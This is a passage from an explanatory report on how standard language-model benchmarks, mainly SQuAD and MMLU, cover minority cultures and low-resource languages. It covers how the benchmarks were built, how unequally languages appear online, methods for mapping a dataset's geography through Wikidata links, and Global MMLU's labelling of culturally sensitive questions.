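# How Standard Language Model Benchmarks Cover Minority Cultures and Low-Resource Languages

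## What are MMLU and SQuAD, and where did their questions come from?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to predict and produce more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Most of the learning happens in a first stage called pretraining, in which the model processes text from websites, books and encyclopedias. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The most common rule is accuracy, the percentage of items a model gets right.

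SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, appeared in 2016 and tests whether a program can find the answer to a question in a short passage. MMLU, short for Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding, appeared in 2020 and is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Both are in English, and both became standard benchmarks. SQuAD's passages and MMLU's questions came from the web.

### The making of SQuAD

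In 2016, reading tests for machines were either written by people but too small to train models on, or large but partly machine-made. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) designed *SQuAD* to be both large and written by people.

The SQuAD team started with a ranking of English Wikipedia's articles by PageRank, which scores a page by the links pointing to it and gives more weight to links from high-scoring pages. They drew 536 articles at random from the top 10,000 and split them into paragraphs. After removing images, tables and any paragraph shorter than 500 characters, they had 23,215 paragraphs.

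The random draw gave each of the 10,000 articles an equal chance, but the earlier cut had already excluded articles that few others link to, however good they were. Subjects that matter a great deal to a small people but have little bearing on the rest of Wikipedia are likely to be covered in such articles. The rule on paragraph length has a similar effect, because it removes a larger share of the text from thinly written articles.

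SQuAD's questions came from crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Rajpurkar and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States or Canada who had completed at least 1,000 tasks and had a 97% acceptance rate. Workers earned $9 an hour and spent about four minutes on each paragraph, typing up to five questions about it and highlighting the answers in the text. The website disabled copying and pasting so that workers would use their own words. Other workers also answered the questions in the portion of the data reserved for testing, which provided a human score to compare with machines' scores. The dataset contains 107,785 question-answer pairs.

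In one SQuAD passage, precipitation is described as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". Every SQuAD answer is a stretch of text from the passage, so in principle a reader could score full marks without already knowing anything about the subject. The main score, F1, gives partial credit when the words of an answer overlap with those the workers highlighted. People scored 86.8% on it, and the simple statistical model in the 2016 paper scored 51.0%.

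### The making of MMLU

MMLU questions come without a passage, so a model has to answer from what it learned in training. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) observed in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that pretraining exposed models to a vast range of specialised material, almost none of which existing tests covered. They wanted a test of the subjects people study, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine.

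Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's questions by hand from free online sources. These included practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use in admissions, and for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Others came from undergraduate courses and from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. They collected 15,908 questions in total. The test set contains 14,079 of these, with at least 100 in each subject. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

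Some of MMLU's 57 subjects have a country in their name, such as High School US History and US Foreign Policy. Others have general names but American content. Professional Medicine consists of questions for the American licensing exam, and High School Psychology resembles the Advanced Placement exams that American students take. One question in High School Government and Politics requires knowing which of four statements James Madison argued for in the tenth *Federalist* paper, one of the essays that urged Americans to adopt their constitution. (The answer is that republican government can reduce the harm that factions do.) A good politics student in Dhaka or Mogadishu might well miss it, but would have no trouble with an Elementary Mathematics question on how many teams of five can be made from 30 players. MMLU contains many questions of both kinds.

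GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, the highest of the general models tested without extra training on question answering. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that experts, each in their own field, would score about 89.8%. Later models have scored far higher than GPT-3.

Little is recorded about the people who created either test. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, examined the papers that introduced 30 popular benchmarks. The SQuAD paper was one of only four that named the country its workers came from or worked in, and the MMLU paper gave none of the details about creators that they looked for. All but one of the 30 benchmarks were in English only, and fewer than half of the papers mentioned this.

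### Low-resource languages and minority cultures

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data, however many speakers it has. Labelled data is text to which people have added the information a program should learn to produce, such as the answers in SQuAD. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard classification, which sorts 2,485 languages into six classes. It measures each language's unlabelled text by counting its Wikipedia pages, and its labelled data by counting its entries in two large catalogues of datasets.

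| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples | What the languages have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri | virtually no text |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Navajo, Bhojpuri | some text, almost no labelled data |
| 2 | Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao, Irish | a small set of labelled data |
| 3 | Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew | a strong web presence, too little labelled data |
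| 4 | Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean, Dutch | a large amount of text, less labelled data than class 5 |
| 5 | Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish, Japanese | plenty of both |

Joshi and colleagues count languages in classes 0 to 2 as having limited or no data. Their opening example shows how little the amount of data has to do with the number of speakers. Dutch has about 29 million native speakers and Somali about 18 million, but at the time of the paper Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500. The dataset catalogues listed 69 items for Dutch and two for Somali.

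The classes date from 2020, and some languages have since moved between them. A more basic problem is that the label "low-resource" covers several different shortages. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) includes both scarce data and poor-quality data, meaning text that does not represent the language as its speakers use it. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) argues that Persian, which many researchers still call low-resource, lacks labelled data for particular purposes, such as specialist fields and varieties other than standard Iranian Persian. Unlabelled text is plentiful, with 72.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in one Persian corpus alone. A language can thus have ample text for training a model but no sound test of what the model learned.

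A minority culture is the shared knowledge and practices of a group that is small or marginal, either within its country or in the text that models learn from. African Americans are a minority who speak English, the best-resourced language in the world. Even so, *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) discusses how models "correct" African American English into the standard variety. Somalis are the majority in Somalia, but their language is low-resource and their culture is marginal in the text that models learn from. Cherokee and Navajo speakers belong to small peoples within the United States, and their languages also have little text.

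The distinction matters because solving one problem may not solve the other. More Somali text would not improve coverage of a minority that writes in English. Coverage can also be uneven among speakers of a dominant language. *CARTE* (2026), a French-language test of knowledge about the 13 regions of metropolitan France, evaluated 35 models and found that accuracy was twelve percentage points higher for the best-known region than for the least-known one.

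### How unequally languages appear online

English accounted for 49.5% of websites in mid-August 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Spanish came second with 6.0%. Arabic had 0.6%, the same share as Hungarian, although Joshi and colleagues put the number of Arabic speakers at 300 million. Bengali had 0.1%, although Roy and Roy (2026), in *Structural Silence*, put its native speakers at about 242 million, some 3% of the world's population. A language's share of websites follows its speakers' wealth more closely than their number. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* notes that languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented online even where they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

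W3Techs counts websites. Another measure counts pages in the archive of Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web and gives the copies away. Mortazavi and colleagues report that English was the main language of 40.58% of the pages in the July 2026 crawl, compared with 1.35% for Turkish, 0.70% for Persian and 0.65% for Arabic. The two measures differ by about nine percentage points for English and give figures of the same order of magnitude for the other three languages.

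Both are less reliable at the low end of the scale. Common Crawl explains that the program that labels the crawled pages can identify only 160 languages, so thousands of others are not counted. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, reports that the crawl probably also undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. Some of the more dramatic claims also need care. Khanna and Li class 27% of the world's languages as "Invisible Giants", which they describe as having millions of speakers and almost no presence online. But their threshold was the median language on each scale, and most languages are small, so the group can include languages with far fewer speakers. The 2,191 languages in Joshi and colleagues' lowest class average fewer than half a million speakers each. Individual cases are better evidence of the mismatch between speakers and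 online content. Khanna and Li report that Javanese, with more than 69 million speakers, has minimal digital content, while Icelandic, with about 320,000, has a great deal for its size.

The little text that exists may also come from few sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports the share of state media in FineWeb-2, a large multilingual collection of web pages for training models. It was 17.8% for Uyghur, 8.3% for Turkmen and 6.8% for Khmer, against 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese. The dataset classes most of the state outlets behind the high figures as government-controlled, so a model that learns about Uyghur life from their pages learns a particular account of it.

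### The shared-source argument

The worry about standard benchmarks rests on putting these facts side by side. It runs as follows.

1. Models learn most of what they know from web text.
2. The makers of standard tests draw their items from the same web, or from material very like it.
3. A community with little presence in that text will therefore tend to be missing from the training data and from the test alike.
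4. A score is an average over the items in the test, so weakness on a subject with no items cannot lower it.

Few people dispute the claim about training. Common Crawl lists well-known training collections that developers have made from its archive, including Google's C4 and Hugging Face's FineWeb, and since December 2024 it has run a project to counter the archive's excess of English. Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU on this premise. They assumed that models had picked up the necessary knowledge from "vast quantities of diverse text from the Internet", and designed the test to measure how much of it the models had retained.

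The claim about the tests is just as solid for SQuAD, because every passage comes from English Wikipedia, which is also in the pretraining text. The claim is weaker for MMLU, whose questions originally came from exam boards and textbooks. MMLU is still tied to the web because students collected its questions online for a test in English, and a subject could be included only if someone had posted plenty of questions about it for free. Hendrycks and colleagues even set aside a category for subjects without thousands of free questions.

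*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) finds that many newer benchmarks made specifically to test cultural knowledge also draw on Reddit, X or Wikipedia, whose users are mostly Western, male and urban. Rankings that use questions from the public are skewed in a similar way. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from a public collection associated with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. English accounted for 76.3% of the conversations, although English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of the world's internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared in only one conversation.

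Models tend to know less about cultures that are missing from their training data, but not always. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), a review of the field, calls the coverage of training data one of the strongest predictors of performance. It adds that performance also depends on other factors, such as how a model splits words into pieces and the language of the prompt. A model may also learn about a Somali custom from an English book. The argument therefore proves only that a high score on such a test is no evidence of whether a model knows about a given culture.

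The shared-source problem is separate from contamination, which is the presence of test items, or translations of them, in the training data. Contamination inflates scores on the subjects in a test, while the shared-source problem concerns subjects outside it and would remain even if no model had seen any of the items. *CulturalBench* (2024) raises a concern close to contamination, that tests taken straight from web pages may be too easy because models may have trained on those pages. Hendrycks and colleagues checked for memorised questions and found no sign of them, though they noted that models had seen related text in Wikipedia. Their check gives some reassurance about memorisation but has no bearing on which subjects the test leaves out.

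Some invented numbers show how much an average can hide. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions on dominant cultures correctly and 50% of those on minority cultures. If *w* is the share of minority questions in the test, then

score = (1 − *w*) × 95 + *w* × 50.

Suppose a model answers 50% of minority-culture questions and 95% of all other questions correctly. It scores 94.05 + 0.50 = 94.55% if minority questions make up 1% of the test, and 76 + 10 = 86% if they make up 20%. At a 1% share, even a model that went from getting every minority question wrong to getting every one right would gain only one percentage point.

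The share of minority questions can also change how two models rank. Suppose another model answers 94.5% of the dominant questions and 90% of the minority ones correctly. On the test with 1% minority questions, it scores 94.46% and ranks narrowly below the first model, though it is nearly as good on the dominant questions and far better on the minority ones. On the test with 20%, it scores 93.6% and leads by more than seven points. A developer who used the first test to choose between them would pick the wrong model for many users.

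Besides adding minority questions, the benchmark's makers have to report scores for each group of questions separately. An overall score of 86% could come from a model that gets 86% right in every group or from one that does much worse on minority questions. Each group also needs enough questions to give a stable score.

### Whether the tests were meant for this

Nobody designed SQuAD or MMLU to measure cultural knowledge, and their defenders can argue that it is unfair to fault a reading test for leaving out Somali customs. Kraft and colleagues found that none of the 30 papers they read gave better social representation as a motive. The usual motives were harder, newer or more realistic tasks.

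The reply holds as long as people use the score to measure what the test contains. SQuAD is the easier case, because the answer is always in the passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 questions by hand and judged that only 9.1% needed outside knowledge to connect the question with the text. SQuAD is therefore a usable test of whether a program can extract facts from clear English prose, even if the prose is mostly about well-known things. Likewise, an American hospital can learn something from a model's score on MMLU's Professional Medicine questions, and MMLU's arithmetic questions have the same answers in every country.

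MMLU was presented from the start as measuring more than its questions cover. Its title refers to "language understanding" without naming a language. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that success on the test takes "extensive world knowledge", and recommended it for finding a model's blind spots. It can find them only within its 57 subjects as English-language study sites present them. A one-sentence disclaimer can show users the limits of a test, as with GPQA, a later test of graduate-level science. Kraft and colleagues report that its developers "make no claim" that its questions are representative of those that come up in scientific practice.

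SQuAD has the same problem when its results are treated as a measure of general reading ability. A model that reads English well may still read Bengali badly, and testing it on more English passages won't reveal this.

Benchmarks can also affect how models are developed. Kraft and colleagues point out that AI companies cite MMLU when they market their flagship products. They argue that good results on popular tests bring visibility and credibility, so developers have a reason to improve whatever those tests measure. If they are right, a test's original purpose does little to limit its effect on models. Developers will work on American law and medicine because these count toward the score, but they will have no such reason to work on Somali or Javanese.

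## How is it measured whom a benchmark represents?

A test might represent one thing well and another badly, so anyone measuring how representative it is must first choose what to compare it with. For a Swahili reading test, there are at least four options. The first is the people who speak Swahili, most of whom live in Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda. The second is the people who use language models in Swahili, who are probably richer and more urban than Swahili speakers in general. The third is the questions those users ask, which may concern English football as often as Tanzanian history. The fourth is the world's knowledge as a whole, in which East Africa is one region among many.

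The users of a service can differ greatly from the world's population. *Search Arena* (2025) collected conversations with web-searching models from 11,650 users in 136 countries. People in Russia made up 9.9% of these users, although Russia has less than 2% of the world's population. People's questions can also differ from those in benchmarks. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with questions that people asked chatbots and each other on Reddit. The benchmarks concentrated on science and looking up facts, while people wanted broader, more practical knowledge.

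Even after a reference group is chosen, "representative" can mean several things, as Chasalow and Levy (2021) show in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*. They describe how the statistician Anders Kiaer, who proposed representative sampling in 1895, thought of a good sample as an "approximate miniature" of the population. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) contrast the miniature, where every group has its true share, with coverage, which they liken to Noah's Ark because every group must be included, whatever its size. The two aims conflict when a group is small. Suppose a people makes up 0.1% of a country. A miniature of 1,000 questions would contain one question about them, too few to show what a model knows. Giving them 50 of the 1,000 questions could show it, but their share of the test would then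 be far larger than their share of the population.

Benchmark makers seldom give enough information to show which group they had in mind. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, checked the documentation of 11 text benchmarks, including MMLU, and five collections of captioned images. All 16 documented where their content came from in a form that others could inspect, but none did so for the intended users or uses they mentioned. *AtlasNLP* (2026) found explicit country information for only 18.2% of 13,462 dataset records. Without it, researchers have to infer a benchmark's geography from its text.

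### From names to countries

*Dataset Geography* (Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2021) introduces a way to compare a dataset's content with a reference group, the speakers of its language. It assumes that people talk more about nearby people, places and events than distant ones, and that the names in a text are enough to show this. As support, it cites research on programs that guess a writer's first language. These programs learn to treat a mention of Finland as a sign that the writer is Finnish, which works only because Finns mention Finland more than others do.

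The method has three steps.

1. A program finds the names of people, places and organisations in the text.
2. A second program, called an entity linker, matches each name to its entry in Wikidata, a free database of facts that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. The linker has to work out from the context whether "Cambridge" means the city in England or the one in Massachusetts.
3. The researchers read off the country from the entry. For a person, they take the places of birth and death and the country of citizenship. For a place, they take the country it lies in, and for an organisation, its location and headquarters.

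Nicolaus Copernicus, for example, was born in Toruń and died in Frombork, both now in Poland. Wikidata lists him as a citizen of the Kingdom of Poland, but the method ignores former states, so he counts for modern Poland only because of the two towns. Albert Einstein counts for both Germany, where he was born in Ulm, and the United States, where he died in Princeton. A question about relativity that names Einstein therefore adds to the count of both countries, although answering it requires no knowledge of either.

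### The measures and a worked example

Faisal and colleagues decided against a single score, because the right one depends on what a dataset is for. They report three things instead:

- **In-country share:** the percentage of country-linked names that belong to countries where many people speak the dataset's language.
- **Countries absent:** the number of countries with no linked name at all.
- **Speaker comparison:** each country's share of the names beside its share of the speakers, which they show in charts.

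They also mention two standard statistics that they did not use. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, would measure how unevenly the names are spread across countries. The Bhattacharyya coefficient would measure how much the distribution of names overlaps with the distribution of speakers.

In a hypothetical example, all speakers of a language live in countries A, B and C, and a dataset in that language contains 100 linked names.

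| Country | Share of speakers | Linked names | Share of the 60 in-country names |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10 | 16.7% |
| B | 30% | 5 | 8.3% |
| C | 20% | 45 | 75.0% |
| Elsewhere | 0% | 40 | not included |

The in-country share is (10 + 5 + 45) / 100 = 60%. For the Bhattacharyya coefficient, let *p*ᵢ be a country's share of speakers and *q*ᵢ its share of the in-country names. Then

BC = Σ √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ) = √(0.5 × 0.167) + √(0.3 × 0.083) + √(0.2 × 0.75) ≈ 0.83.

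The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no country in common.

A reader needs both the in-country share and the coefficient. The share does not depend on how the names divide among the three countries, so it would still be 60% if all 60 names came from C, although the coefficient would drop to 0.45. The coefficient excludes names from other countries. With five names from A, three from B, two from C and 90 from elsewhere, it would be a perfect 1, although the in-country share would be only 10%.

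A coefficient of 0.83 also sounds better than it is. Country A has a third of the names its number of speakers would warrant, and C has nearly four times as many as its number would warrant. A ratio for each country shows these gaps more clearly. *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (2023), which examined how often language models mention each country, counts the countries that fall short of a reference distribution by more than a chosen factor. With a factor of 1.5, the count in the example would include A and B, which together have 80% of the speakers.

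The Gini index runs from 0, when every country has the same number of names, towards 1, when one country has them all. For *n* countries with *x*ᵢ names each and a mean of *x̄*,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*).

For the three countries above, the index is 0.44. It would be 0, the best possible value, if each country had 20 names, but 0.2 if the names were split 30, 18 and 12, in exact proportion to the speakers. The index is therefore best when countries have equal numbers of names, whatever their populations. This suits someone who wants every country covered, but not someone who wants the benchmark to match each country's share of speakers.

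The number of absent countries is the easiest measure to understand and the easiest to improve. One name is enough for a country to count as present, so a larger dataset will usually have fewer countries missing simply because it contains more names.

### The geography of SQuAD and Natural Questions

Faisal and colleagues compared the questions in four question-answering datasets, leaving out the accompanying passages. The figures below are for English.

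| Dataset | Origin of the questions | In-country share | Countries absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | real searches on Google | 80% | 49 |
| SQuAD | crowdworkers reading Wikipedia passages | 63% | 93 |
| TyDi-QA | people writing separately in each of 11 languages | 57% | 113 |
| MLQA | English questions, later translated into six languages | 53% | 80 |

Faisal and colleagues call Natural Questions a prime example of a representative dataset because its questions come from Google searches, which people all over the world make in English. For the other datasets, researchers asked people to write questions. India, which has a very large English-speaking population, ranks third among countries in Natural Questions and seventh in SQuAD. MLQA and the English part of TyDi-QA contain almost no names from Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa.

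The difference in absent countries is partly due to dataset size, because the study used 307,373 questions from Natural Questions and 130,319 from SQuAD. The in-country share is better evidence because it does not automatically rise with the number of questions. But 80% is easier to reach in English than in most languages. English-speaking countries include the United States and Britain, and more text exists about them than about almost anywhere else, so an English dataset could reach 80% without a single name from Africa or India.

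Faisal and colleagues also linked the names marked in MasakhaNER, a collection of African news text, to countries. In the Swahili part, only about 17% of the linked names belonged to the five main Swahili-speaking countries, and 156 countries and territories were absent. Speakers of the other languages were better represented. In the Dholuo part, for instance, more than 80% of the names had a connection with Kenya, where most Dholuo speakers live. In WikiANN, a collection drawn from Wikipedia, the countries with most of a language's native speakers typically supplied only 10% to 20% of the names. Local news text thus tended to be much closer to its readers than Wikipedia text. A later thesis, *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), applied the same method to MasakhaNER 2.0 and found that more than half of the names were African. It concluded that the dataset properly represents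 the continent, although a continent is a very broad reference group for a set of separate languages.

#### Wealth and population

To find out what drives these patterns, Faisal and colleagues fitted linear models that predict the logarithm of the number of names from each country. They tried several predictors, alone and together, and tested each model on held-out data. The table gives the share of the variation in the test data that each model explained, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

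| Predictor | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gross domestic product (GDP) | 0.516 | 0.535 |
| Population | 0.277 | 0.395 |
| GDP per person | 0.127 | 0.144 |
| Distance from countries that speak the language | 0.062 | 0.030 |
| GDP and distance | 0.552 | 0.550 |
| GDP, distance and population | 0.534 | 0.550 |

A country's GDP predicts its presence in SQuAD much better than its population does. Populous countries tend to have large economies, so the separate figures for GDP and population can't be added together. The stronger evidence is that adding population to GDP and distance made the predictions for SQuAD slightly worse, when it should have improved them if the questions followed population. For Natural Questions, adding population made no difference until the model also included GDP per person, which raised the figure to 0.570. Natural Questions therefore follows population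 more closely than SQuAD does, but it still follows GDP more closely than population.

Later studies with newer tools found the same link in collections of captioned images. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the country in English captions that mention a place. The United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48% of these captions. The rank correlation between countries' caption counts and their GDP was 0.82, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. Nayeem and Rafiei found a mean correlation of 0.778 across five collections, three of which Basu and colleagues did not examine. Developers use these collections mainly for training, so the results are not direct evidence about benchmarks. But they make it unlikely that the pattern in SQuAD is specific to one dataset or one program.

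The places that captions mention also depend heavily on the language they are written in. South America accounted for 1.8% of the places in Basu and colleagues' English captions and 26.4% in their Spanish ones. A test-maker who uses text in the language being tested starts with more local material, even if rich countries remain prominent in it.

One can object that wealthy countries belong in the data as often as they appear. Faisal and colleagues concede in a footnote that Western culture and politics affect the whole world, so the excess of Western names "might actually reflect the true interests of people everywhere". They still think that GDP ideally should not matter, and that a good dataset would reflect a mixture of speaker population and distance. A measurement can show that SQuAD's coverage follows GDP, but whether that is a fault depends on the choice of reference group, which in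 turn depends on whether the test is supposed to match what people ask about or where they live.

#### Scores by region

Linking questions to countries also lets researchers score each region separately. Faisal and colleagues did this for two models that answer questions in Telugu, a language of southern India. One was trained on Telugu questions from TyDi-QA, the other on SQuAD and machine translations of it. The SQuAD model scored 63.7 on questions with European names and 45.9 on those with Asian names. The TyDi-QA model scored 77.3 and 77.9. An overall score would have shown that the TyDi-QA model was better, but not that its advantage was mostly on questions about Asia. Some regional groups were very small, however. In Bengali, one model scored 0 for Oceania and the other 100, probably because that group had only one question or very few.

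*ListQA* (2026) tests models on producing lists of facts, and 78% of its items come from North America. All the model families did worst on African and Asian content, but there were so few items from these continents that they hardly affected the overall score.

### Who wrote the popular benchmarks

The places a benchmark covers may depend on who made it. Kraft and colleagues set out to compare the two in their survey of 30 benchmark papers, mentioned earlier. They took the 20 most cited question-answering and reading benchmarks still in active use and added ten that often appeared in reports on leading models. Two people read each paper and recorded what it disclosed about the benchmark's creators.

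People wrote, labelled or checked the data for 29 of the 30 benchmarks, and wrote the items for 20. Half of the 30 used workers from Mechanical Turk. Of the 29 papers, 17 gave no information about the people involved, and none gave their age, gender or ethnicity. The four papers that named a country or region all named the United States, Canada or North America. The researchers were also concentrated in Seattle. Thirteen papers had an author at the Allen Institute for AI there, and eight had one at the University of Washington.

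Kraft and colleagues then linked names in 20 of the datasets to Wikidata. Most of the locations were in North America and Western Europe. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, the United States accounted for 56% of the place names, Britain for 9% and Canada for 2%. In StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, the United States accounted for 31%, Britain for 15%, and Brazil and Japan for 4% each. BoolQ's questions, like those in Natural Questions, come from real searches, which do not guarantee a wide spread of countries, at least when the searches are in English.

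The results on religion are weaker evidence. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religious labels in 14 of the 15 datasets with enough labels to analyse. But Christianity is the world's largest religion, so it would also be in the top three if a dataset matched the world's population exactly. The labels are also sparse. In HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the analysis found 22,189 entities but only 541 religious labels. Christian labels ranked highest across the datasets, but Kraft and colleagues did not measure how far they exceed Christians' share of any reference group.

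Too few papers described the creators to test whether the creators' backgrounds caused the skew. Those backgrounds are a plausible explanation, since people tend to write about what they know, but so are the Wikipedia passages and the English language. The available information is not enough to separate the three explanations.

### The limits of counting names

Name-linking works only on questions that contain names. The question "What should a guest bring to a wedding?" has different answers in different cultures, but name-linking doesn't count it toward any country. More than half of the English captions that Basu and colleagues examined gave no clue to a country, and for kitchens and living rooms the figure was above 80%. The method is therefore least informative about everyday life, where cultures differ a great deal.

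The method failed badly on MMLU. Kraft and colleagues found fewer than 100 entities in it, all of them classes such as body parts and cell types, and left it out of the 20 datasets. They explain that MMLU's designers wanted knowledge that is not in Wikipedia. That cannot be the whole explanation, because MMLU has questions on American history and politics that name people such as James Madison, who has a Wikidata entry. Either the linker missed these names or it ran on only part of the test, so the result is not evidence that MMLU is neutral between countries.

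Nayeem and Rafiei offer a measure that doesn't rely on names. They searched 11 text benchmarks for spellings, date formats, clock times and units of measurement that differ between American and other usage. American forms made up between 62.4% and 94.4% of the matches, depending on the benchmark. In MMLU, 26.6% of the questions contained at least one match, and American forms made up 66.9% of the matches even when spelling was excluded. These conventions can affect scores. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, they rewrote correct answers in equally valid forms, and the share that the official scorer accepted as exact matches fell from 100% to 33.3%. The sample was small, so the true drop could be between about 36 and 92 percentage points. These conventions only hint at content, since a question on Nigerian law can use American spelling. Researchers have had to read and label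 MMLU's questions by hand to find out what they require a person to know.

#### Errors in linking

When a question does contain names, the programs may miss them or match them wrongly. Basu and colleagues tested several ways of finding the country in a text. An older name-finding program identified the country in 57% of ordinary captions that had one, but in only 21% of sentences about cities in ten countries with small economies, such as Botswana and Tajikistan. Such errors make poor countries seem rarer in the text than they are. A newer method based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 93% and 91%. Basu and colleagues used this method for their main study and still found a strong link with GDP, so faulty programs cannot be the main reason for the link, at least in English captions.

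Linking is harder in other languages. Faisal and colleagues ran their linker on English sentences and their translations, which ought to produce the same entries. The first choice agreed in 19.9% of cases for Romanian and in 1.5% for Inuktitut, a language of the Canadian Arctic. Because many languages lack a good program for finding names, they also tried skipping that step and giving the linker whole sentences. In Swahili, only 30% of the resulting entries matched those from the usual procedure, yet the in-country share hardly changed, from 15.3% to 16.9%. Faisal and colleagues take such results as a sign that the maps are robust, but both versions used the same linker and so could share its mistakes. *Think Before You Link* (2026), a study of entity linking in several languages, warns that linkers may be less reliable on names from marginalised communities, which are rarer in Wikipedia.

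Kraft and colleagues' linker probably mistook ordinary first names for those of famous people in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems about invented people. It linked the problems to 480 real people and 99 fictional ones, and the most common occupations among the men included several kinds of athlete. If these matches are false, the countries recorded for GSM8K are those of the celebrities and have little to do with the problems.

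#### Gaps in Wikidata

Even a perfect linker cannot match a person who has no entry, and Wikidata's coverage is uneven. In *Filling in the Blanks?*, Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies of Wikidata's gaps and noted that most volunteers contribute only to a few subjects that interest them. In *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, Kronk (2026) examined the entries of about 6.5 million people. Only 38% of the entries listed a citizenship, and Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53% of those citizenships, although they have 14% of the world's population.

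These gaps lower the in-country share for low-resource languages. Suppose a Swahili dataset contains 60 East African names and 40 foreign ones. If Wikidata has entries for all the foreign names but only half of the local ones, the linker will find 30 local names out of 70, and the in-country share will be 43% instead of 60%. Faisal and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the share for low-resource languages for this reason, so their 17% for Swahili is a rough figure and may well be too low. The comparison between SQuAD and Natural Questions is more reliable because both are in English and went through the same programs.

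#### Countries and minorities

The method's most serious limit for minority cultures is that it counts by country. Faisal and colleagues give the example of Basque, whose speakers live in Spain and France. A Basque dataset full of names from Madrid and Paris would have a high in-country share even if it contained nothing from the Basque Country. The method also ignores migrants, who may speak a language far from the countries where it is dominant.

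Wikidata is little help for counting below the country level. Kronk found that only 1.2% of the people in it had a stated ethnicity, so a researcher counting Kurdish or Navajo names would miss nearly all of them. Of the birthplaces that Kronk could classify, 2.5% were rural, compared with 27.4% for the world's population. A benchmark can therefore include many names from a country but almost none from its villages and minorities.

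More mentions of a country do not necessarily mean more varied coverage. Norway appears more often than Mexico in the largest collection that Basu and colleagues studied, but its images are less diverse. The captions for Norway are mostly about mountains, views and bridges, while those for Mexico cover subjects such as policing and migration. A benchmark could likewise mention Norway often but have no questions about the Sami, the indigenous people of northern Norway.

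More detailed maps would solve only part of this problem. A map by region would correctly assign a question about who designed the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao to the Basque Country. But the answer is Frank Gehry, a Canadian-American architect, and a model can answer correctly without any command of Basque or information about Basque life.

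## How much of MMLU depends on knowledge of Western countries?

Counting names failed on MMLU, so people had to read its questions to find out what knowledge they require. For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), 200 professional and volunteer annotators read 2,850 questions, about a fifth of the test. Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, led the project, which also produced versions of MMLU in 41 other languages.

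### How people labelled the questions

The sample contained 50 English questions from each of the 57 subjects. At least three annotators read each question, and more than three read 96.4% of them. They decided whether a correct answer required any of three kinds of knowledge:

- **Cultural knowledge:** the beliefs, values, customs or art of a particular group.
- **Geographic knowledge:** facts tied to a region, including its history, laws and units of measurement.
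- **Dialect knowledge:** slang, idioms and other regional features of English.

A question received a tag if at least half of its annotators chose that tag. Singh and colleagues call questions with any tag culturally sensitive and the rest culturally agnostic. They describe the tagging rule as a majority vote, but two annotators out of four were enough, so questions on which annotators split evenly count as sensitive.

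| Subject | What the question asks | Label |
|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Policy | how American expansion changed after 1865 | sensitive |
| Professional Accounting | when a seller's warranty arises under the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of American business laws | sensitive |
| Prehistory | the name of a type of Arctic stone technology | sensitive |
| High School Statistics | what a Type II error would mean for a machine that makes ball bearings | agnostic |
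| Nutrition | why blood tests for micronutrients can mislead when a patient has an infection | agnostic |
| High School Geography | which kind of society is most likely to face population pressure | agnostic |

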